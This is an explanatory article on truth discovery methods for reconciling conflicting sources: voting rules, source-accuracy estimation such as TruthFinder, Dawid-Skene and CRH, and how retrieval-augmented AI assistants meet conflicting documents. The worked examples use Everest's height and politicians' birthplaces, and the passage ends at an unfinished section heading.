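# Reconciling sources that conflict: truth discovery methods and their use in AI assistants

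## What it means for sources to conflict

Truth discovery, also called data fusion, is the study of how to find the true answer to a factual question when sources contradict each other and nobody knows beforehand which are reliable. Database researchers developed many of its methods, mostly to merge facts from large numbers of websites. The same problem now arises in AI assistants, which search for documents and write an answer from what they find.

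In *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015), Li, Gao and colleagues introduce the subject with the height of Mount Everest. The top Google results included three figures: 29,035, 29,002 and 29,029 feet. The most frequent was 29,035, so a simple vote picks it. They take Wikipedia's figure, 29,029, as the truth and use the case to argue that a vote goes wrong when sources differ in quality.

Each of the three numbers comes from a real survey. The 29,002 dates from 1856. The 29,035 comes from a 1999 GPS expedition sponsored by the National Geographic Society. The 29,029 is a conversion of 8,848 metres, a height that the Survey of India set in 1955 and that stayed official until 2020, according to the earth-science series EarthDate. On December 8, 2020, the presidents of China and Nepal jointly announced a new height of 8,848.86 metres, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2020). *Mount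 Everest is more than two feet taller, China and Nepal announce* (Wilkinson, 2020) gives the new height as 29,031.69 feet. The National Geographic Society adopted the figure two months later. The survey's "truth" of 29,029 is therefore out of date. It is about 2.7 feet below the new height, while the majority's 29,035 is about 3.3 feet above it, so the minority value is still closer by about seven inches.

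A question has to be fairly exact before it has one true answer. Even the new figure for Everest's height is an estimate that depends on a convention. Khimlal Gautam, who led the Nepalese survey, told Wilkinson that surveyors look for the "most probable value". The International Association of Geodesy's *New Height of Mount Everest* adds that the sea level from which surveyors measure can differ by up to two metres between national systems, so the two governments had to agree on a common reference before they could agree on a height.

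### Items, claims and the gold standard

A *source* is anything that makes claims, such as a website, a database, a document or a person. A *data item* is one question of fact about one thing. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015), a study of stock and flight websites, builds each data item from an object and an attribute. For example, the object might be a particular flight on a particular day, and the attribute its actual departure time. A *claim* is the value that one source gives for one data item. The *true value* is the one that matches the world, which for actual departure time is the minute the aircraft leaves the gate.

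*From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) describes the input as a table with a row for each data item and a column for each source. Many cells are empty because few sources cover every item. The task is to infer the true value of each item and, in the process, the quality of each source.

*Single-truth* items have one true value, such as a person's date of birth. *Multi-truth* items have several, such as a book's authors or a person's children. A source that gives one birth date in effect rejects all others. But if a source lists only one of a book's two authors, its answer is incomplete, not false, and it is a mistake to count the omission as a vote against the other author. Most methods nevertheless assume a single truth. A few items have no true value, such as the date of death of someone who is still alive.

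To test a method, researchers compare its output with a set of answers called the *gold standard*. *Precision* is the share of the method's output values that match it. For stocks, Li, Dong and colleagues built the gold standard by taking a vote among five well-known financial sites, on items that at least three of them covered. For flights, they used the airlines' own websites for 100 randomly chosen flights. They acknowledge that researchers who cannot observe the facts themselves have to trust some source. The stock test therefore partly measures how well a method reproduces the opinion of five websites. Checking answers by hand is also expensive, so gold standards tend to be small. In *Truth Discovery*, a 2018 encyclopedia entry, Berti-Équille warns that two methods with the same score on a sparse gold standard may perform differently in reality. A gold standard can also be wrong. A 2015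 test that used 29,029 feet for the height of Everest would have marked the current official height as an error.

### Why the problem is circular

*Source accuracy* is the probability that a claim from the source is true. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), a proposal for rating websites by the correctness of their facts, uses essentially this definition. Someone who knew every source's accuracy could choose sensibly among their claims, but measuring accuracy requires counting how many of a source's claims are true. Usually nobody knows either the accuracies or the true values, and working out one requires the other.

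The survey by Li, Gao and colleagues illustrates the idea with three sources that give the birthplaces of six politicians:

| Birthplace of | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland |
| Lincoln | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky |
| Gandhi | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai |
| Kennedy | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
| Obama | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya |
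| Roosevelt | Georgia | New York | New York |

Majority voting gives Kenya as Obama's birthplace, and it can only pick at random for Gandhi's because all three sources differ. According to the survey, truth discovery identifies Source 2 as the reliable source and so returns the correct birthplaces, Hawaii for Obama and Porbandar for Gandhi.

This illustrates the aim, but the table alone cannot produce that result. Suppose Source 2 is right about everything. Then Source 3 has three correct answers out of six, Source 1 has one, and the most accurate source supports every accepted value. Now suppose instead that Source 3 is right about everything, so that Washington was born in Maryland, Gandhi in Mumbai and Obama in Kenya. Source 2 then has three correct answers, Source 1 still has one, and the result is just as consistent. The pattern of agreement stays the same if Sources 2 and 3 are swapped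 along with Washington and Obama. A method that starts by treating all sources alike and uses only this pattern therefore gives no reason to prefer either source, whereas readers side with Source 2 because they already know where Obama was born.

The two ways to break such a tie are outside knowledge, where even a few items with known answers can help, and more claims from the same sources. If the sources had also given the birthplaces of a thousand other people, one of the two would almost certainly agree with the rest more often than the other did. Most methods depend on such differences. They start with equal weights for all sources, then re-estimate the values and the weights in turn until both stop changing. They therefore need many overlapping claims, and they need the early majority to be right more often than not, because a first round of mostly wrong answers gives more weight to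 the sources that gave them.

### Where the methods came from, and what they take for granted

The oldest setting is database merging, where programmers at first used fixed rules, such as keeping the value from the most recently updated source or taking the average, maximum or minimum. Crowdsourcing posed a similar problem, because someone has to combine answers to the same question from several workers of unknown skill. The web then supplied conflicting claims in large numbers. According to Berti-Équille, TruthFinder, which Yin and Han published in 2007, was the first method to estimate how trustworthy sources are using Bayesian analysis, which updates probabilities based on evidence. Within a few years, Dong and colleagues at Google were applying such methods to 1.6 billion distinct facts from more than a billion web pages.

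Nearly all this work starts from a table of claims that somebody has already extracted, matched to the right data items and put in one format, so that "29,029 feet" and "8848 meters" count as the same claim about Everest. This preparation can take a lot of work. Li, Dong and colleagues found 333 differently named attributes on 55 stock websites and reduced them to 153 by matching them by hand. They also had to keep "6.7M" and "6,700,000" from counting as a disagreement.

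Ordinary text is harder to prepare. A program has to find the words that state a fact, decide which person or thing they refer to (that "Thomas Cruise Mapother IV" is the actor Tom Cruise, for example), and decide which relation they express. Dong and colleagues describe all three steps as error-prone. They used twelve extraction programs, and the accuracy of the extracted facts ranged from 9% for the worst program to 78% for the best. A wrong cell in the finished table doesn't show whether the website was wrong or the program misread a correct page. *Knowledge-Based Trust* therefore tries to estimate the two kinds of error separately.

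Berti-Équille lists the further assumptions that each claim has a known source, that no source contradicts itself, and that true claims come from many more sources than false ones do. She calls the last an important limitation. It is least likely to hold in cases of organised misinformation, where people would most want help.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Researchers call the facts it stores in its numerical parameters during this process its parametric knowledge, or its memory. This memory doesn't include private documents or events after training. *Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) adds a search step. Developers split a collection of documents into passages and index them. When a user asks a question, the system ranks the passages by how closely they match it, often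 by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. It adds the top few to the model's input with the question, usually with an instruction to rely on them, and the model writes an answer. Assistants with web access work the same way and may search several times before they reply. Because the search ranks passages mainly by relevance, two pages that give different heights for Everest can both rank highly for a question about its height.

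A *conflict between documents* occurs when retrieved documents contradict each other, such as when one page gives Mount Everest's height as 29,029 feet and another as 29,031.69. A *conflict with memory* occurs when a retrieved document contradicts what the model learned in training. If the training text mostly gave the old height and the model retrieves a single page with the new one, it has a conflict with memory even though no retrieved documents disagree. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey, names updated information as a common cause. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) calls the two types "inter-context" and "context-memory" conflict. It also lists a third, conflict within the model's own memory, which shows up when the model answers the same question differently after it is reworded. An older survey, *Trends in Integration of Knowledge and Large Language Models* (2023), uses "internal conflict"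 for a clash between the model and the documents and "external conflict" for a clash among the documents.

A reader can spot a conflict between documents, but a conflict between documents and a model's memory also depends on what the model has learned, so researchers have to test for it. A question that produces such a conflict in one model may not produce one in another. *ReCon* (2026) first asks the model each question without documents and compares its answer with the gold standard. It can then create a conflict with memory by supplying only documents that support a wrong answer if the model was right, or documents that support the right answer if the model was wrong. For some of the questions that the model gets wrong from memory, *ReCon* supplies one correct document together with up to three that contradict it.

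In truth discovery terms, the model's memory acts like one more source, with its own column in the table. This source is awkward to handle because its claims have no date or origin, and people see them only if they ask.

### What a database has and an assistant lacks

The stock study by Li, Dong and colleagues covered 16,000 data items a day from 55 websites, on every weekday of July 2011. The flight study covered 7,200 items a day from 38 websites throughout December 2011. On average, about 36 of the stock sites (66%) gave a value for any one item. Four fifths of the stock sites covered more than half of the items, so a typical site made over 8,000 claims a day. An assistant, by contrast, has perhaps five or ten passages about one question, and each source may have made only one relevant claim.

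A source's accuracy is hard to estimate from only a few claims. If someone checks *n* of its claims against known answers, and errors are independent, the standard error of the estimate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the source's true accuracy. For a source that is right 90% of the time, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points with 8,000 claims and about 21 points with two, which is too large to distinguish a good source from a mediocre one. Truth discovery is harder because it has no known answers to check against. If every source makes only one claim, its estimated accuracy depends entirely on whether that claim is accepted, so the estimate adds nothing to a plain vote count.

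Small sources are a known problem in the older literature too. Li, Gao and colleagues note that methods may be unable to rate sources with only one or two claims, and that such sources can make up most of the data. In Google's collection, half of the web pages yielded a single fact each. One remedy is to pool a website's pages and keep a running record of how often the site is right, but an assistant can use that record only if someone built it before the question was asked.

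An assistant works from passages of free text rather than a table, so the language model has to find the claims, decide whether they concern the same data item, reconcile their units and choose among them, often while writing a single reply. A mistake at any of these steps can look like a judgement about which source to believe. But free text also carries information that a table usually drops. Along with the height of Everest, a passage may give the year of the survey, state whether the height includes the snow on the summit, and mention that an older figure is still in print.

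## Majority and weighted voting

The simplest way to settle a conflict is a majority vote, which picks the value that the most sources give. A weighted vote counts more accurate sources more heavily. Both are easiest to analyse when the accuracy of each source is already known.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result in 1785. Applied to sources, it concerns a data item with two possible values, one true and one false. Every source has the same accuracy *p*, which is above one half. The sources also err independently, so learning that one is wrong gives no information about whether another is wrong. Under these premises, the probability that the majority is right rises as the (odd) number of sources grows, and it approaches 1. For *N* sources it is

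P(*N*) = Σ C(*N*, *h*) *p*^*h* (1 − *p*)^(*N* − *h*), summed from *h* = (*N* + 1)/2 to *N*,

where C(*N*, *h*) is the number of ways to choose which *h* sources are right. Three sources with accuracy 0.6 give 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. Eleven such sources reach 75% and 101 reach 98%, as List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculate.

The effect reverses if accuracy is below one half. A majority of 101 sources with accuracy 0.4 is right only about 2% of the time. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, report that if average accuracy is above one half, the majority becomes almost certainly right as the number of sources grows without limit, even if some sources fall below one half. The average is a poorer guide in small groups. In their example, three voters with accuracies 1, 0.28 and 0.28 average 0.52, but the majority is right only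 48% of the time because the two weak voters are often wrong together and outvote the perfect one.

Two websites that have never copied from each other may still not be independent, because both may rely on the same press release. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes such shared evidence as a common cause, which makes sources tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose each source has accuracy 0.7 on the 90% of questions where the available evidence is sound, and 0.3 on the 10% where it is misleading. Average accuracy is 0.66, so if the sources were independent, Condorcet's theorem would predict that the majority of a thousand is almost certainly right. But with this shared evidence, the majority would be right on about 90% of questions and wrong on nearly all the rest, and adding more sources would not help.

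Dependence between voters can also make the majority more accurate. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, imagine three voters, one of whom is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which. The other two are each right with probability *r*. If *r* is 0.9, each voter has an overall accuracy of 0.6, yet the majority is right 81% of the time, compared with 64.8% for three independent voters of the same accuracy. Unanimous votes are always wrong in this example, because one voter always is.

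The theorem also requires the sources to be equally accurate. *Less is More* (Dong, Saha and Srivastava, 2012) gives an example with three independent sources that state people's gender, recorded as one of two values, with accuracies 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324, or if exactly two are, which has probability 0.468. The total is 0.792, so adding two sources that are each better than a coin toss gives a less accurate result than using the best source alone. The paper reports a similar decline in real data on 100 books, where a majority vote got 93 author lists right using the 583 most accurate bookstores and 78 using all 894.

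### The best weights for two possible values

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, asked how people with the same goal but different abilities should combine their judgements. One of their examples is a firm run by its three department heads. The best rule, which Shapley and Grofman also give, is a weighted vote in which a source with accuracy *A* has the weight

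ln(*A*/(1 − *A*)).

This is the logarithm of the odds that the source is right. To derive it, suppose that some sources claim X, the rest claim Y, and the two values were equally likely before anyone saw the claims. If X is true, every source that claims X is right and every source that claims Y is wrong. Because errors are independent, the probabilities multiply:

Pr(claims | X true) = (product of *A* over the sources for X) × (product of 1 − *A* over the sources for Y).

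If Y is true, the two groups swap roles. Dividing the first probability by the second leaves a factor of *A*/(1 − *A*) for each source that claims X and the inverse factor for each source that claims Y. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

ln[Pr(claims | X true)/Pr(claims | Y true)] = (sum of the weights for X) − (sum of the weights for Y).

X is therefore the more probable value exactly when its supporters have the larger total weight. No rule can be right more often than one that picks the more probable value for every possible pattern of claims. If X was more likely than Y to begin with, the logarithm of those prior odds is added to X's total. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, point out that the rule is the same as naive Bayes, a standard statistical method for combining independent pieces of evidence.

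A source with accuracy 0.5 has weight 0, since its claims are no better than coin tosses. The weight is 0.41 at 0.6, 2.20 at 0.9 and 4.60 at 0.99. It is negative below one half, so a claim of X from a source with accuracy 0.4 counts as mild evidence for Y. The base of the logarithm makes no difference because changing it rescales every weight equally. (The weights that Shapley and Grofman print are base-10 logarithms, although their text calls them natural ones.)

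If all the sources are equally accurate, only the size of the lead matters. With accuracy 0.6, a vote of 51 to 49 and a vote of 2 to 0 both leave the winner with a 69% chance of being true. In practice, a near-even split among many sources may suggest that they are less accurate than 0.6, because so many of them must be wrong. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats the accuracies as fixed.

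For the sources with accuracies 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the two weaker ones have a combined weight of 0.81, well below the best source's 2.20, so the weighted vote always matches the best source and is right 90% of the time. Weak sources become useful when strong ones disagree, as in Shapley and Grofman's example of five voters with accuracies 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. A majority vote is right 87.7% of the time and one of the best voters alone 90%, while the weighted vote reaches 92.7%. The three weaker voters affect the weighted result only when the two strong ones disagree, by breaking the tie.

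### More than two possible values

Many data items, such as a flight's departure time or a mountain's height, have more than two possible values. List and Goodin extend the jury theorem to this case, in which the value with the most votes wins, even with less than half of them. If the sources are independent and each is more likely to give the true value than any particular false one, the true value is the most likely winner, and its probability of winning approaches 1 as the number of sources grows.

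A source can meet this condition while being wrong most of the time. List and Goodin calculate the results of a vote among three options, where each voter picks the correct one with probability 0.4 and the others with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25. The correct option wins outright 41% of the time with 11 voters, 69% with 101 and 96.5% with 1,001. With few voters, the correct option may be the most likely to win and still lose more often than it wins.

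If there are *n* false values and a mistaken source is equally likely to give any of them, the condition becomes *A* > (1 − *A*)/*n*, or *A* > 1/(*n* + 1). With ten false values, any accuracy above about 9% satisfies this condition.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, derive the weights for this case. If a value *v* is true, each source that claims *v* had probability *A* of doing so. Each other source gave one particular false value, with probability (1 − *A*)/*n*. Hence

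Pr(claims | *v* true) = (product of *A* over the sources for *v*) × (product of (1 − *A*)/*n* over all other sources).

Multiplying and dividing by (1 − *A*)/*n* for each source that claims *v* gives

Pr(claims | *v* true) = (product of *nA*/(1 − *A*) over the sources for *v*) × (product of (1 − *A*)/*n* over all sources).

The second product is the same whichever value is true, so it has no effect on the comparison. The logarithm of the first is the sum of the weights

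ln(*nA*/(1 − *A*))

over the sources for *v*. Dong and colleagues call this sum the value's confidence, C(*v*). If all values were equally likely beforehand, the probability that *v* is true is e^C(*v*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all *n* + 1 possible values. A value that no source gives has confidence 0 and contributes 1 to that sum.

With *n* = 1, the formula reduces to the two-value weight. For larger *n*, every source's weight increases by ln *n*, so the total for a value depends more on how many sources support it and less on differences in their accuracy.

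### The same three sources with ten false values

Suppose the source with accuracy 0.9 claims one value and both sources with accuracy 0.6 claim another. With two possible values, the 0.9 source is probably right. With ten equally likely false values, the other two probably are:

| | One false value | Ten false values |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the 0.9 source | 2.20 | 4.50 |
| Weight of each 0.6 source | 0.41 | 2.71 |
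| Combined weight of the two 0.6 sources | 0.81 | 5.42 |
| Chance that the 0.9 source is right in this conflict | 80% | 28% |
| Chance that the two 0.6 sources are right in this conflict | 20% | 69% |
| Overall accuracy of a majority vote, with ties broken at random | 79.2% | 85.0% |
| Overall accuracy of the weighted vote | 90.0% | 92.2% |

The 69% comes from the formula for the probability of a value. The two agreeing sources contribute 15 × 15 = 225, the best source contributes 90, and the nine values that nobody gave contribute 1 each. The total is 324, and 225/324 is about 0.69. The chance that all three sources are wrong is 9/324, or about 3%.

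The result changes because mistaken sources are less likely to agree when there are more ways to be wrong. Two sources with accuracy 0.6 are both right 36% of the time and both wrong 16% of the time. With a single false value, two wrong sources must agree. With ten, they agree one time in ten, so both sources give the same false value 1.6% of the time. Ignoring the third source, the value they agree on is then correct with probability 0.36/(0.36 + 0.016), or about 96%, compared with 69% when there is only one false value. Similarly, two independent surveys that both report a height of 8,848.86 metres are much less likely to agree by coincidence than two people who both answer "yes".

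In this example, the two sides have equal weight when there are four false values. With five or more, the agreeing pair wins. The weaker sources then improve the result, since the weighted vote is right 92.2% of the time, compared with 90% for the best source alone.

### When some false values are more popular than others

False values are seldom equally common. Dong and colleagues note in *Integrating Conflicting Data* that an out-of-date value, or one similar to the truth, can occur more often than other false values. For example, two pages could plausibly both give the outdated 1999 figure of 29,035 feet for Everest.

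The strength of agreement as evidence depends on the chance that two mistaken sources give the same false value. This chance is the sum of the squares of the false values' shares of errors, or 1/*n* if all *n* shares are equal. In an example from *Less is More*, the most popular false value accounts for 80% of errors, the next for 16%, the next for 3.2%, and so on. Two mistaken sources then agree about two thirds of the time. Even with a hundred false values, agreement is about as weak a sign of truth as it would be with 1.5 equally likely ones.

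In that example the 0.9 source again disagrees with the two 0.6 sources. A weighted vote based on a hundred equally likely false values gives the 0.9 source a score of 6.8 and the pair about 10, so the pair wins. But the probability that the 0.9 source is right and the other two share a false value is about 0.10, compared with 0.036 that it is wrong and the other two are right. The vote therefore picks the less likely value, because errors are less varied than assumed.

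Popular errors also raise the accuracy that sources need for a majority vote to work. If a share *s* of a source's errors go to one false value, the source gives the truth more often than that value only if its accuracy *A* is greater than *s*/(1 + *s*). This threshold is 44% for *s* = 0.8, but would be about 1% with a hundred equally likely false values. Below the threshold, adding sources makes the popular false value more likely to win.

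PopAccu, the method that *Less is More* proposes, estimates the popularity of false values from the claims. For each value, it assumes that value is true and measures how the remaining claims are distributed among the others. Dong and colleagues prove that with this method, adding an independent source never lowers the expected accuracy of the result if the source gives the truth more often than any particular false value. Majority voting lacks this property, and the weights ln(*nA*/(1 − *A*)) have it only if false values are equally likely. In simulations with 10,000 data items, one source with an accuracy of 0.9 and up to nineteen with an accuracy of 0.6, PopAccu ranked first, those weights second and majority voting last.

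A few claims are nevertheless a poor basis for estimating how popular each false value is. When three sources give only two distinct values, PopAccu treats each value as the only possible error if the other is true. It therefore weights the sources as if only two values were possible, and chooses the value given by the source with 0.9 accuracy. That choice is correct for the skewed errors in the example. With ten equally likely false values, PopAccu makes the same choice from the same three claims, but the other value has a 69% chance of being true. The right choice depends on which wrong answers people tend to give to this kind of question, and three claims provide very little evidence of that.

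### Accuracies close to 1

The weights rise steeply as accuracy approaches 1. With two possible values, a source rated 0.9 can outvote five opposing sources rated 0.6, and a source rated 0.999 can outvote seventeen. If the second source's real accuracy is also 0.9, overrating it by about 0.1 more than triples its weight. An accuracy of exactly 1 gives an infinite weight, so contrary evidence cannot change the result unless it includes another source with an extreme rating. Dong and colleagues therefore warn against assigning very high or very low accuracies.

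Such ratings can easily arise from small samples. A source with true accuracy 0.9 has a 12% chance of answering all of twenty test questions correctly, and it would then be rated infallible if its raw score were used. A common statistical remedy is to add one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary wrong answer to the record, which gives an estimate of 21/22, or about 0.95, and a weight of 3.0. Dong and colleagues instead use the average probability that a source's claims are true, which stays below 1 as long as any claim remains in doubt.

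Multiplying probabilities can also produce excessive confidence even when no single rating is extreme. Ten sources with accuracy 0.9 that agree on one of two values yield odds of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to one. Those odds are correct if the sources are independent, but if all ten took the value from the same place, the odds are only nine to one. Detecting copiers is therefore important.

### When a simple vote is good enough

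Majority voting and weighted voting give the same result if all sources are equally accurate. They can also agree when accuracies differ, because a weight matters only if it changes which value wins. With three sources and two possible values, majority voting is the best rule whenever the two weaker sources together outweigh the strongest. Shapley and Grofman compare a group with accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70 to one in which the least accurate member improves from 0.55 to 0.65. In the first group, the best rule is to follow the strongest member, who is right 70% of the time, while the majority is right 67.3% of the time. In the second, majority voting is better because the majority is right 71.9% of the time. Choosing the wrong rule lowers accuracy by less than three percentage points in either group, so rough estimates of source accuracy would do almost as well as exact ones.

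A large number of sources can also make up for low accuracy. *Less is More* calculates that when there is one false value, 41 independent sources with accuracy 0.6 are together right about 90% of the time, the same as a single source with accuracy 0.9. Shapley and Grofman suggest that a simple majority may be close to the best rule in large groups. *Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) finds that when members' skills are only partly known, following the top expert is far more likely than a majority vote to be exactly the best rule, especially in large panels, under its assumptions about how skill is distributed. This is compatible with Shapley and Grofman's suggestion, since a majority vote can fall slightly short of the best rule and still be right nearly every time.

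Following the best source also requires knowing which one it is. When there are two possible values and the sources have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, picking a source at random is right 70% of the time on average. A majority vote is right 79.2% of the time and doesn't require knowing which sources are reliable.

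## Estimating how accurate each source is

A weighted vote requires knowing how accurate each source is, which people seldom do. Truth discovery methods estimate accuracy from the claims themselves by repeating two steps. They use the current weights to choose a value for each data item, then recompute each source's weight from how well its claims match the chosen values. Because the weights usually start equal, the first round amounts to a majority vote. The survey by Li, Gao and colleagues presents this loop as the field's general procedure.

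### The loop by hand

In the survey's table of six politicians' birthplaces, each source has one vote in the first round. The winners are Virginia for Washington, Kentucky for Lincoln, Massachusetts for Kennedy, Kenya for Obama and New York for Roosevelt, with a three-way tie for Gandhi. If the tie goes to Porbandar, which is Source 2's value, Source 1 matches two of the six winners, Source 2 matches five and Source 3 matches four.

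Adding one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each source's record avoids infinite weights and gives estimated accuracies of 3/8, 6/8 and 5/8. The weights ln(*A*/(1 − *A*)) are then −0.51, 1.10 and 0.51. In the second round, the weights of the two sources for Kenya add up to 0, so Hawaii wins by 1.10 to 0. Virginia beats Maryland by 0.59 to 0.51. All six accepted values are now Source 2's, and a third round doesn't change them.

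| Round | Weight of Source 1 | Weight of Source 2 | Weight of Source 3 | Obama's birthplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Kenya |
| 2 | −0.51 | 1.10 | 0.51 | Hawaii |
| 3 | −1.10 | 1.95 | 0 | Hawaii |

The loop has recovered a minority value that voting misses, but only because the tie was broken correctly. If the tie goes to Source 3's Mumbai, the same arithmetic ends up accepting everything Source 3 claims, including Maryland and Kenya. If it goes to Delhi, as in the survey's row of voting results, Sources 2 and 3 get equal weights and Obama's birthplace remains tied.

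The result also depends on the choice of weights. With the accuracies themselves as weights, Kenya keeps its lead over Hawaii, by 1.00 to 0.75. Kenya also stays ahead under the formula for several equally likely false values if there are more than three false values, because two sources are then less likely to agree by mistake.

### TruthFinder and Investment

TruthFinder, the 2007 method by Yin and Han, gives each source a trust score *T* and each value a confidence score. In the basic version, the confidence of a value is

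1 − (product of 1 − *T* over the sources for the value),

which is the probability that at least one of those sources is right, if they are independent. The new trust score of a source is the average confidence of its claims. Two sources with trust 0.8 give a value a confidence of 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. But if two other sources with trust 0.8 support a rival value, it also gets 0.96, although at most one of the two can be true. Pasternack and Roth (2013), in *Latent Credibility Analysis*, criticise the method for this.

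The full version also lets similar values support each other. If a source reports a patient's height as 175 cm, that lends some support to 176 cm but little to 185 cm. It then compresses the scores to allow for sources that are not really independent, which can leave very small differences between values. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (Waguih and Berti-Équille, 2014) gives an example in which four sources list the affiliations of four computer scientists, and only one source is always right. TruthFinder gave all four sources the same trust score and got one affiliation right. For one scientist, it scored AT&T at 0.50101 and the correct answer, Microsoft Research, at 0.50100.

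Pasternack and Roth (2010), in *Knowing What to Believe (when you already know something)*, proposed Investment, in which each source divides its trust equally among its claims. If source *s* has trust *w* and makes *m* claims, it invests *w*/*m* in each. The score of a value is

(sum of *w*/*m* over the sources for the value)^1.2.

Each source then collects a share of that score in proportion to what it invested, and its new trust is the sum of these returns over all its claims. Because of the exponent, a source gets back more from a claim when other sources also make it. For example, a source with trust 1 and ten claims invests 0.1 in each. If no other source supports a claim, the source gets back 0.1^1.2 = 0.063. If an identical source makes the same claim, the two share 0.2^1.2 = 0.145, or about 0.073 each, 15% more. Because these numbers can grow or shrink without limit, the method rescales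 them after every round.

Investment has no model of how errors arise, so its scores can't be interpreted as probabilities. Pasternack and Roth acknowledge in their 2013 paper that users can rarely tell in advance which exponent suits a problem, and that a source score of 6, for example, means little by itself.

### Accuracy as an average probability

The Bayesian methods replace these scores with probabilities. They compute the probability of each value with the formulas for weighted voting, then set a source's accuracy to the average probability of its claims:

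*A* = (sum of the probabilities of the source's claims)/(number of its claims).

If a source makes three claims with current probabilities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.30, its new accuracy is their average, about 0.68. A doubtful claim therefore counts as partly right, whereas a method that counts winning values treats each claim as entirely right or entirely wrong.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava used this average in 2009. The same rule follows from SimpleLCA, the simplest model in *Latent Credibility Analysis*. SimpleLCA assumes that a source gives the true value with probability *A* and otherwise picks one of *n* false values at random. Let *P* be the current probability that a given claim is true. The best estimate of *A* maximises the sum, over the source's claims, of

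*P* ln *A* + (1 − *P*) ln((1 − *A*)/*n*).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the average of *P*, if every accuracy was equally plausible beforehand. TruthFinder also takes an average, but of confidence scores that can add up to more than 1 for a single data item.

### Dawid and Skene's model

A statistical model from medicine predates all of these methods. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) estimated how often observers make mistakes in patient records when nobody has the true answers. Their model gives each source a table of error rates, called a confusion matrix, instead of a single accuracy. Each entry θ(*j*, *k*) is the probability that the source reports category *k* when the truth is *j*. The model also includes π(*j*), the share of items whose true category is *j*.

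They fitted the model by expectation-maximisation (EM), a general technique for estimating a model when part of the data is hidden. The expectation step computes the probability of each possible truth for each item:

Pr(truth is *j*) ∝ π(*j*) × (product over sources of θ(*j*, the category that the source reported)).

The maximisation step treats these probabilities as fractional counts. It sets π(*j*) to the average probability of *j* over all items, and a source's θ(*j*, *k*) to the total probability of *j* over the items the source labelled *k*, divided by the total probability of *j* over all the items it labelled. The two steps then repeat.

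A confusion matrix helps when a source's errors run mostly in one direction. Suppose 80% of flights are on time, and a website reports all of those correctly but lists half of the delayed flights as on time. Its reports of a delay are always right, and its overall accuracy is 90%. A model that uses only the overall accuracy treats an "on time" report as nine times as likely for a punctual flight as for a delayed one, which gives a 97% probability that the flight is on time. The correct factor is two, since the website gives that report for every punctual flight and half of the delayed ones, and the correct probability is 89%.

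With four categories, this model has twelve free error rates to estimate for each source, instead of one accuracy. The categories must also mean the same thing for every item, as "on time" and "delayed" do. Birthplaces don't fit, because each person has a different set of candidate places. For such items, researchers use a "one-coin" version, which gives each source one accuracy and spreads its errors evenly over the false values. This is the same model as SimpleLCA.

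Researchers now apply the model to language models that label or grade text. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it when several language models label the same items and each may have its own systematic bias. *AGORA* (2026), which combines ratings from several language models, points out that the model is wrong for hidden qualities that vary continuously, such as how good an essay is, because it assigns every item to one of a few classes.

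### Minimising the distance between claims and truths

Li, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Resolving Conflicts in Heterogeneous Data by Truth Discovery and Source Reliability Estimation*, treat truth discovery as an optimisation problem. Their method, CRH, looks for the values and weights that minimise

Σ *w*(*s*) × *D*(*s*), summed over sources,

where *D*(*s*) is the total distance between the claims of source *s* and the chosen values. For categories, the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For numbers, it can be the squared or absolute difference, scaled by how widely the sources vary.

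Without a limit on the weights, the sum could fall forever as the weights became more and more negative. CRH therefore requires the sum of e^(−*w*(*s*)) to equal 1. For fixed values, the best weights are then

*w*(*s*) = −ln(*D*(*s*)/(total distance of all sources)).

After the first round of the birthplace example, with the tie going to Porbandar, Sources 1, 2 and 3 have four, one and two errors. Their weights are 0.56, 1.95 and 1.25, so Hawaii beats Kenya by 1.95 to 1.81. If the constraint instead required non-negative weights whose squares sum to 1, the minimum would be zero, reached by giving one source all the weight and accepting everything it claims.

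When the weights are fixed, the best value is a weighted vote for categories. For numbers, it is a weighted mean if distances are squared and a weighted median if they are absolute. CRH can therefore use numbers and categories together to judge a source. In the paper's example, three databases give the city and height of five people. For Joe, Source 1 correctly gives Washington, DC, while Sources 2 and 3 give New York. The cities alone hardly distinguish Source 1 from Source 3, but Source 3's heights are far from those in the other two. For Bob, it gives 1.90 m, while Sources 1 and 2 give 1.72 m and 1.70 m.

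| Round | Weight of Source 1 | Weight of Source 2 | Weight of Source 3 | Joe's city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.13 | New York |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.01 | Washington, DC |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.01 | Washington, DC |

Here the loop recovers a minority value without a lucky tie-break, because the heights provide extra evidence about how reliable each source is. This works only if a database that is inaccurate about heights is also inaccurate about cities, as CRH assumes.

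### How agreement reveals accuracy

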